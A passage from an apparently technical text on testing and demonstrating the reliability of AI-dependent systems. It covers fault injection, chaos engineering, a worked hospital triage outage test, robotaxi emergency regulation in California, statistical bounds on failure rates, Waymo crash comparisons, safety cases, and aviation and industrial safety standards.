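The weeks without a finding could easily have been mistaken for evidence of safety. But a guided search can also miss faults in situations unlike those it learned from, because its predictions are least reliable there.

Testing with damaged inputs takes less work because a team can use old records. The most informative errors to inject are plausible ones, which simple checks can miss. If a nurse types a temperature of 101.3, in Fahrenheit, into a field for Celsius, a range check rejects it. But if a patient's weight of 154 pounds is recorded as 154 kg, the value is unusual but possible, so it can pass the check and more than double a dose based on weight.

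Missing data need a separate test, since Kopanitsa found that they coincided with the loss of calibration in all four hospital systems he studied. A hospital can remove 5%, 10% and then 20% of the vital signs from old records, find the level at which the risk scores become unreliable, and set its alarm for missing data below that level.

### Links, tools and suppliers

A slow connection can do more damage than a broken one. Suppose a service receives 10 requests a second and has 200 worker processes, each of which waits for the model's reply. If replies take 2 seconds, about 20 workers are busy. If the model's supplier stops replying and each worker gives up only after 60 seconds, the service needs 10 × 60 = 600 workers. All 200 are occupied within 20 seconds, and the service can't handle new requests, even those that don't use the model. With a limit of 5 seconds, 50 workers are enough.

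Disconnecting the supplier would not reveal this problem if each request then fails at once and frees its worker. To reveal it, the tester has to inject a delay. Automatic retries make delays worse, and they multiply across layers of software. If three layers each try three times, one request can turn into 27.

Test results for AI agents can also depend on which faults are injected. A team that injected only clean error messages, and not the lost confirmations that UndoBench used, could easily think its agent is much more dependable than it is.

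The hardest supplier fault to notice is a wrong reply that arrives on time and in the expected format. A tester can simulate this fault on recorded cases by substituting a weaker model or replacing a tenth of the answers with wrong ones, then count how many cases go through before a monitor reacts.

### Disrupting a live service

Test environments differ from the real service in their traffic, their settings and the people on duty. Netflix therefore began around 2010 to shut down its own live servers at random, using a program called Chaos Monkey. It ran the program during working hours, when engineers were there to fix whatever broke. *Chaos Engineering* (2016), by Basiri and colleagues at Netflix, describes the wider method.

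The team first picks a measure of normal service. Netflix used the number of videos customers started each second. The team then states a hypothesis, for example that this number will not fall if one server group disappears, and tries to disprove it. It limits the fault to a small share of users, compares them with a similar group it leaves alone, and sets a stop condition in advance.

The scope and the stop condition together limit the harm. If an experiment affects 1% of a service's 100 requests a second and takes 30 seconds to stop, at most about 30 requests fail before service returns to normal.

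That calculation assumes that the team sees the failures immediately. The team can see a missing or late answer, but if the insurance company injected wrong categories into live claims, it might not learn the correct ones for 30 days, and by then people would have acted on the errors. Faults that produce plausible wrong answers belong in shadow mode or on recorded cases.

Deliberately disrupting a working service sounds reckless, especially in a hospital. But hosted models already fail often enough that the hospital will have the outage anyway, probably at a worse hour and without a spare nurse standing by. (Real outages are also free tests, if someone records the same measurements.)

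### A complete test for a triage tool

Suppose an emergency department uses a hosted language model to read each patient's complaint and vital signs and suggest one of five levels of urgency, which a nurse confirms. If the model is unavailable, a hospital computer calculates a simple score from the vital signs and the nurse chooses the level without a suggestion. A nurse needs four minutes per patient with the model and seven without it. One desk receives 12 patients an hour.

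The hypothesis is that if the supplier's service goes down for an hour, every patient at this desk still sees a triage nurse within ten minutes, the fallback rarely ranks an urgent patient too low, and no records are lost.

The test needs a recorded part because an hour at one desk has too few patients to measure accuracy. If the fallback ranked 2% of urgent patients too low, an hour with 12 patients would reveal no error 78% of the time, even if all of them were urgent. The team first runs the fallback on 400 recorded urgent cases, with nurses deciding from the score. Two senior doctors have already agreed on the right level for each case. The fallback passes if there are at most four errors. A fallback with a true error rate of 2% would pass about one time in ten, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 95% of the time.

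The live part takes place on a quiet weekday morning. A technician interferes with the supplier's connection for one desk only. For the first ten minutes replies arrive 30 seconds late, and for the next 50 minutes none arrive. The shift leader knows the time of the test, and a second nurse is on call.

| What the team measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| First late reply to alarm | 1 minute |
| Alarm to fallback score on the nurse's screen | 1 minute |
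| Alarm to second nurse at the desk | 10 minutes |
| Longest wait to see a triage nurse | 10 minutes |
| Urgent recorded cases that the fallback ranks too low | At most 4 of 400 |
| Patients missing from the records or entered twice | None |
| Decisions labelled as made with the model or with the fallback | All |
| Reconnection to normal use of the model | 15 minutes, and only after 20 stored cases all get their known level |

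The technician restores the connection at once if any patient has waited 15 minutes, if a nurse or doctor thinks a patient is at risk, or if a real emergency begins. Before the test starts, the team tries out the switch that restores the connection.

The length of the test matters because delays build up over time. Without the model, one nurse can see 8.6 patients an hour, so the queue grows by 3.4 an hour. After ten minutes, a new patient waits only about four minutes, so a test that stopped there would have made a plan with no second nurse look adequate. The wait passes ten minutes after about 25 minutes and reaches 24 minutes by the end of the hour. Two nurses can see 17 patients an hour, so the queue disappears.

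If any mark is missed, the team fixes the cause and repeats the whole test, because a fix can introduce a new fault, such as alarm software that responds faster but loses records. It also makes sense to repeat the test every few months and whenever the supplier changes the model.

### NIST's draft evaluation framework

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST published in August 2026, describes a method for designing tests of AI systems. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". An organisation builds its own assessment, in which Events and Tools produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the triage example, the blocked connection could serve as an Event, the software that times each step as a Tool, and the time to switch as data for a Block on recovery.

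Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The hospital would start from its goal of seeing patients within ten minutes, not from the tests its software vendor offers. At the last stage it would ask what the results prove, because a pass on a quiet Tuesday is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a Saturday night.

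The draft sets no standard list of tests, which is reasonable given how much AI systems differ, but it means an organisation can follow all four stages without deliberately causing a fault. Fault injection and recovery don't appear in the abstract, so the organisation has to include them in its objectives.

According to Marks, the draft also warns of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A hospital that always rehearses the same one-hour outage will get good at handling that outage. Varying the time, the desk and the kind of fault makes it harder to prepare for just one scenario. The draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. NIST (2025) had already piloted a combination of model testing, attacks by testers and field testing. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, so the details may still change.

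### Exercises with outside responders

A hospital can run the triage test alone, but a robotaxi company cannot test by itself whether an ambulance can get past its stranded cars. It can start with scenario simulation, running a blackout or earthquake thousands of times while varying the number of dark traffic signals, the speed of its remote helpers and the share of cars without a phone connection. In the earlier queue example, ten extra seconds per request doubled the wait, so the time per request would be the first thing to measure in an exercise.

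Simulations contain only the problems that somebody programmed. In a tabletop exercise, people from the company and the emergency services talk through a scenario while a facilitator introduces new problems. These exercises are cheap and can reveal, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to move the cars. An on-road exercise uses real vehicles and phone lines, so it can be used to measure how long each step takes.

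During the San Francisco blackout, according to SFMTA, the city told robotaxi companies at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37 to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car still blocked an additional fire unit, and at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. In a tabletop exercise, participants might have ticked off "send message to companies" and moved on. A drill in which ten dispatchers called the hotline at once would have exposed the hold times at little expense.

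In February 2026, San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to require driverless-car operators to prepare for emergencies. Under proposals from the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, operators would have to write emergency plans, consult the affected agencies on drafts, and update the plans as their fleets or service areas grew. They would also have to join tabletop exercises and, where an agency asked for them, on-road exercises. If local authorities requested it, operators would have to give them the number, length and location of their cars' stoppages.

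All of these duties would grow with the size of the fleet and its service area. Up to 64 of the stoppages in December needed someone to fetch the car. If ten recovery crews take half an hour per car, they need a little over three hours to fetch 64 cars. A fleet ten times as large might have 640 stranded cars, which would take the same crews 32 hours. A successful exercise with a small fleet is therefore poor evidence that a large fleet would pass.

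Waymo had told the commission two weeks earlier that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for this rulemaking. It said its cars had handled dark signals in the vast majority of cases and it had already found ways to prevent a repeat. It also has incident managers on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists.

That is a fair answer about blackouts, if the changes work. It is less convincing about emergencies in general, because Waymo's cars also got stuck in floods in the spring, ran out of battery in gridlock in July and got stuck again in the November storm. A fire chief can't tell from the number of specialists whether anyone will answer the phone. The city is also making a fairly modest request, for consultation and joint tests rather than a veto over where the cars drive.

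### What California has decided

So far, the commission has not adopted the proposals. In August its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that before approving it, the staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the staff found that this answered the request. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff ruled the objection out of scope, and referred road safety to the DMV and broader policy to the rulemaking in which San Francisco had filed its proposals.

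CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), the first in that rulemaking, was proposed in September. The commissioners adopted it by 5 votes to 0 on 3 December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). The decision covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, disclosure of operating areas, airports and new vehicle types, and leaves the proceeding open. It does not cover disaster planning. The city had asked for that to come early in the proceeding, and at least that part of its request has failed.

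Other parts of the state government have done more. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, manufacturers must update their plans for dealing with first responders every year and provide a two-way link that responds within 30 seconds. When officials order an emergency area cleared, a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

A new California law, SB 1246, adds requirements for autonomous vehicle manufacturers to send local technicians to incidents and to notify local governments when a whole system fails. It also adds penalties for blocking emergency operations. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that most of the law applies from July 2028.

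The DMV's time limits would make good pass criteria for an exercise. A company can direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, but a car stuck behind three others can't leave. The limits don't cover this problem, and only an exercise is likely to reveal it.

### Events on nobody's list

According to Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, whose criticisms of Waymo appeared earlier, both want extra permit requirements for operators whose fleets pass a certain size, to ensure that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman gives the example of an earthquake, but that is an event everyone knows to plan for, and NIST's criterion is about unexpected events.

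Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, argue that a resilience strategy that relies mainly on a list of damaging events is unlikely to succeed. A resilient system has to cope with events its designers could not have predicted, and designers cannot list such events or create artificial training data for them. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but the reasoning is general.

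They add a mathematical argument about training. A learning system minimises its average loss over all situations ω,

R(θ) = ∫ L(ω, θ) dP(ω)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If a set of situations D has probability ε, its share of this integral shrinks to zero along with ε. Suppose a disaster comes up once in ten million decisions and costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error. It adds 0.0001 to the average loss. A model with a 5% rate of ordinary errors gains just as much by lowering that rate to 4.99%, which is probably far easier, so training has almost no reason to prepare it for the disaster.

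The proof holds the loss fixed while the probability falls. Designers could keep the disaster important by assigning it a large enough loss, but only if they knew about the event. The argument is a strong warning about training but a weaker objection to testing, because a tester can cause a rare event instead of waiting for it or weighting it by its probability.

The usual way to prepare for unlisted events is to test the loss of a function, whatever the cause. A storm, a cyberattack, an unpaid bill or careless digging can each cut a hospital's network link, leaving the triage desk with the same problem. Chaos Monkey applies this principle by shutting down a server without simulating a particular cause.

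The functions a system depends on are also few enough to list. A triage desk, for example, might depend on six: electricity, the network, patient records, the model, the alarm and a second nurse. If each can be missing, late or wrong, there are 18 tests of a single failure and 135 tests of two failures at once. A team could run most of these on recorded cases and a handful live.

Removing components works well for testing missing functions but less well for testing functions that give wrong outputs, because a model can be wrong in countless ways. It also misses failures that occur while every function is working. The Waymo car that drove into a flooded road in April had detected the water, and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had working brakes and steering. Testing for such failures requires scenarios, so testers must again list the events in advance.

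Large emergencies, like the blackout, also raise demand while they remove functions. If the triage desk lost its model while 24 patients an hour arrived instead of 12, two nurses could see only 17 of them, and a plan that had passed every test of a single fault would fail. Tests of lost functions should therefore include some runs at double the usual load.

Matthiesen and colleagues cite a design rule that helps with the rest, which is to question every assumption the designers know they have made and work out what happens if it is false. For the triage desk, two such assumptions are that the alarm still works when the network is down and that the second nurse isn't already covering for a colleague. The rule does not find assumptions that nobody has noticed, but a facilitator from outside the hospital or a drill at an unexpected time may reveal a few.

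## How much evidence shows that a system is reliable enough

If the triage desk passed all 153 tests in which one or two functions fail, the hospital would have good reason to trust its plan more. How much more depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble real emergencies. A simple formula gives the effect of the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record still leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

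n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, it would complete n trials without failure at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is reliable enough.

For the triage desk, 153 tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. This limit is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real emergencies, but the team chose them from a list.

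With a constant failure rate λ, the same reasoning gives 3/λ hours of failure-free running. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of a system on a large airliner to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the time to about 342 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of existing traffic. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Each death along the way would increase the number of miles required.

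| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes more driving than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, an analyst must observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet with half the death rate would have to drive twice as far for the same precision.

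Derek Jones, who studies evidence in software engineering, called the 400-year figure silly in a mailing-list exchange in December 2025. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, a decision made before those 100,000 cars are on the road. Both are right, because they are addressing different questions. Robotaxi companies are in a position between these two cases, because they expanded city by city and could use the miles from one stage as evidence for the next.

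### The older argument about software

Software engineers had this dispute over aircraft a generation earlier. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing of such software takes an impractical amount of time, and they examined two possible ways to avoid this.

Reliability growth modelling was one attempt to avoid excessive testing. Engineers record the time between failures as they fix bugs, fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli found that this doesn't remove the need for excessive testing. Engineers care about the last stretch of the curve, where failures are millions of hours apart, but they have no data there.

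The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. This works only if the versions fail independently, and language models often don't. For two versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, checking independence directly means looking for joint failures over about 300 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, framed the problem as one of updating beliefs. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate, treats all rates as equally likely, and then sees T hours without a failure. The chance of another t clean hours is

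T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is therefore one half, and the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. They applied the approach to airliners and concluded that the limited operating time before certification added almost nothing to the confidence the assessor already had.

The argument has held up well, though it applies only to extreme reliability targets. A company that wants its claims model to crash less than once a month can show this in a few months of ordinary use.

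### Starting from earlier confidence

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have reviewed its design, run simulations and driven it on test tracks. Kalra and Paddock's formula ignores all of this evidence, which Strigini considers unrealistic. Using the evidence is difficult, however, because an assessor can rarely say how likely each possible failure rate is, and a convenient guess can make the conclusion look far stronger than the evidence justifies.

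Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less and assumes the worst about the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out a simple case. If an expert is sure with probability 1 − x that a system fails on fewer than a share y of demands, the chance that it fails on the next demand is at most

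x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails in fewer than one in 100,000 uses can guarantee only that the chance of failure in any one use is at most about 1%. This is because, in the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The 1% doubt therefore adds about a thousand times more to this limit than the claimed failure rate does.

Failure-free operation reduces that doubt. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any driving, that the death rate is at most some very low value ε, and let p be the limit to be shown. The least favourable assumption is that a good car has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above p. (A much worse car would be easier to rule out.) After n miles without a death,

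confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Take p as the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε as a hundredth of it.

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Someone who starts undecided needs almost the same distance as under the rule of three, while someone who starts 90% confident needs about a quarter of that distance. Strigini and his colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's problem. He reports that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the final level of confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

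This is more realistic than counting miles alone, but it is also easier to abuse. Raising the initial figure from 50% to 90% cuts the required mileage by 204 million miles, and the engineers who supply that figure often work for the company that wants to launch. An outside assessor should ask what evidence, other than miles, justifies the figure.

### Milder events and weighted tests

Assessors can also count injuries, which are more frequent than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. If deaths were a fixed share of injuries, fewer injuries would mean proportionally fewer deaths. But the known share comes from crashes between human drivers. An automated car that avoids the crashes drunk drivers cause but occasionally fails to recognise a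 lorry could have few crashes and a high share of deadly ones.

Testers can also learn more from each test by running rare conditions far more often than they occur in use, then correcting for this afterwards. For example, 10,000 random trips might include ten with standing water, but a simulator can run 10,000 trips that all have it. The correction uses an operational profile, which lists the conditions a system will meet and how often it will meet them. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of use and the system fails there at rate λᵢ, the overall failure rate is Σ wᵢλᵢ.

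Suppose a car's failures, of any kind, occurred at these rates in tests:

| Condition | Failures per 10,000 trips | Share of trips, dry city | Share of trips, wet city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Rain or darkness | 5 | 9.9% | 29% |
| Standing water | 300 | 0.1% | 1% |
| All trips | | 1.7 failures per 10,000 | 5.2 failures per 10,000 |

The same car fails three times as often in the wet city. Standing water accounts for more than half of the failures there, although only one trip in 100 encounters it.

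The method depends on a complete list and an accurate simulator. A condition missing from the list gets a weight of zero, as children did in the reweighting example, and a simulator that models water incorrectly will give a precise but wrong rate for it.

### What an update does to old evidence

All of these formulas assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini accepts that this is usually false but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the best conditions will also fail under real ones.

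Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, so each version covers 16 million miles. If there are no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate is 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. If the operator gives miles from the previous version half weight, miles from the version before that a quarter, and so on, the total approaches 32 million and the limit is still about nine times the human rate. If old miles keep 90% of their weight at each release, the total approaches 160 million and the limit falls to 1.7 times the human rate.

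The conclusion depends mostly on how much the assessor discounts evidence from earlier releases, and the data alone don't determine that discount. Nearly all of the old evidence should still count after a release that changes only the map colours on the passenger's screen, but much less of it should count for driving near construction cones if the release changes how the car weighs cones against other hazards. Regression tests can help an assessor choose the discount.

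Waymo combines its driverless miles across software releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole over the years, but it does not show that the latest release is as good as earlier ones. Waymo says it judges each release separately, by internal criteria.

A new city raises the same problem, and insurers have to put a price on it. Actuaries use credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to self-driving fleets. In its standard form,

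estimate = Z · (rate in the new city) + (1 − Z) · (rate elsewhere), with Z = n/(n + K)

where n is the distance driven in the new city. If a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and four crashes in its first 2 million miles in the new city, and K is 8 million miles, then Z is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.96. The constant K is smaller if cities differ a lot, so that local experience counts sooner. Estimating K takes data from several cities, which only a large operator has.

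### Robotaxi crash statistics

The largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for or with Waymo, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

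Waymo has since used the same methods to update the figures, which now cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

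The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo gives more weight to the human figures from areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for Waymo would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

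The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that operators must file with NHTSA and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

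How much safer a self-driving car appears depends heavily on the comparison group. In San Francisco, IIHS found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's human benchmark for the streets it uses, corrected for unreported crashes, is 6.71. The updated rate for Waymo's cars there is 0.67, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because denser streets are more dangerous, but its cars still have a much lower rate.

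Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers crashes from all operators, Jang (2026) found that someone was injured in 28% of crashes for driverless cars, 44% for occupied driverless cars and 66% for human drivers, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good defense of the overall result, but the exact size of the injury reduction remains uncertain.

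Other limits are harder to correct:

- Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where California barred its cars in November 2026, and the five cities get hardly any snow.
- In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.
- Other companies don't publish enough mileage, so nobody outside can calculate their rates. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles.
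- Small groups give unstable results. IIHS found 19% more cyclist crashes for Waymo than for people, but from only three crashes. Waymo's larger data set has 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

Raw counts can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per mile was falling.

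Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, as the company says. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, regardless of who caused it.

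The evidence from milder crashes, used as a proxy for serious ones, is favourable. In these figures, about one in 18 human injury crashes is serious, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo, so the human ratio doesn't carry over to robotaxis. The difference favours Waymo here, but it is based on about three serious crashes and could go the other way in a new setting such as a freeway.

The combined evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets is strong. Two groups with different methods and interests reached the same conclusion, and the difference in crash rates is too large for any one of these biases to explain.

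### Why crash rates miss city-wide emergencies

A long stop during the San Francisco blackout counts as a crash in Waymo's data only if somebody hit the car. A stopped robotaxi that blocks an ambulance adds no crashes or miles, so the data covers only part of the harm.

The blackout also accounts for very little of the mileage. If all 829 cars in the affected area had driven at 10 mph for the full eleven hours, they would have covered 91,000 miles, or 0.03% of Waymo's total. The fleet could have performed ten times worse than usual that day without noticeably changing the average.

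The miles also don't count as separate trials of recovery. All the cars in a blackout depend on the same helpers, phone network and software, so one city-wide emergency is closer to a single trial than to 829. With so few trials, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is needed instead of the rule of three. A company that handled three such emergencies perfectly could claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 63%. It would need 29 without a failure to bring that limit below 10%. No city has that many blackouts, and Waymo's record includes clear failures.

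Evidence about recovery therefore has to come mainly from drills, injected faults and measured response times, which a company can repeat as often as it needs.

### Safety cases for cars

Counting failures cannot settle the hardest questions, so the car industry increasingly relies on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The basic reason to write one, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), is that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state exactly which respects and conditions it covers.

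A company might claim that its robotaxi fleet will not obstruct emergency crews during a power cut. It could argue that the cars cross junctions without help when the traffic lights are out, that helpers can answer the remaining requests for help, and that dispatchers can always reach the company. A drill of the hotline could be evidence for the last argument.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, lists hazards and topics that the developer must address in such a case. The first edition was published in 2020 and the third in March 2023. The standard requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim is no longer true. If the case assumes that the hotline answers within a minute, the developer should re-examine that part of the argument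 after a 53-minute call.

The best feature of a safety case is that evidence from operation can refute its claim that the system is safe. The main drawback is that the developer writes the argument and can easily look for supporting evidence rather than flaws. The public can rarely check the argument, since companies seldom publish their safety cases in full.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It connects machine learning to two older car standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers harm from a design that works as intended but can't handle a situation. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify and check its data, assemble an assurance argument, and keep monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, an interim document that ISO must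 confirm, convert into a full standard or withdraw after a few years.

Neither document is law. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA responds to problems with investigations and recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate.

California's April 2026 rules add safety cases to its permit system. A company must submit a safety case as it moves from testing with a safety driver to testing without one and then to public service. The DMV's 2025 proposal also set minimum test distances at each stage, of 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 miles for heavy autonomous trucks, which the state had not previously allowed.

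Completing a minimum of 50,000 miles is weak evidence of reliability by itself. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had 0.2 police-reported crashes on average over that distance. A car that crashed twice as often would still have a 67% chance of completing it without a police-reported crash. The requirement gives the company time to find obvious faults in the places where it plans to operate, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

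The rules also require companies to report when their cars become immobilised, so regulators will get data on some of the failures that crash rates leave out. The DMV can now restrict a fleet's area, size or operating conditions, as well as suspend its whole permit. These narrower restrictions can match the evidence, which may be strong for city streets and weak for other roads.

### Approval in aviation

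Before a new type of aircraft carries passengers, its maker must show the regulator that the system as a whole meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers calculate the system's failure rate from the measured rates of its parts. Because software has no such rate, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, instead requires more thorough reviews, tests and records when an error would have worse consequences. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that standards of this kind offer no guidance on predicting reliability from how software was developed, because no available method gave results that deserved confidence.

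Part of this process does not work for machine learning, because reviewers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and a trained network has no such lines. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA left more autonomous systems for later. Its central idea is learning assurance, in which the developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data cover them, tests how well the model generalises to new data, and then checks that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one in the laboratory.

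When EASA made its proposal, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, were still drafting a matching process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its first edition is meant for models that finish learning before they enter service, so a retrained model would need checking again.

| | Cars in the United States | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before launch | The manufacturer, plus state permits for driverless operation | The aviation regulator |
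| Numerical target | None in UL 4600 | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for the whole system |
| Main evidence for AI | Safety case, road miles, simulation | Learning assurance, under proposals not yet in force when EASA consulted |
| Software updates | Frequent, usually without prior approval | The maker shows that the changed version still complies |
| Evidence from use | Large, since fleets drive millions of miles a week | Small for AI so far |

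Aircraft makers keep old evidence valid by changing little, while robotaxi companies change their software often and rely on gathering new evidence quickly. The second approach works only for failures common enough to appear between releases. For rare failures, robotaxi companies have no advantage over aircraft makers and usually have less documentation. Approving a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, is a possible compromise.

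### Functional safety and the statistical standard

Factories, railways and power plants use functional-safety standards, above all IEC 61508. Its strictest level for continuous operation allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at that level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate so low a failure rate. Under the rule of three, demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 years of testing without a dangerous failure.

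ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers how AI fits into these standards. It sorts AI technology into three classes. For class I, engineers can apply the existing standards as they are. For class II, they can't fully do so, but they can identify the properties the system needs and find methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, no such methods are known. The report also separates uses by how directly the AI affects safety, from AI that makes the decision to AI that has no influence because other components isolate it.

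This is a good reason to move AI out of the critical role, for example with run-time assurance. A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

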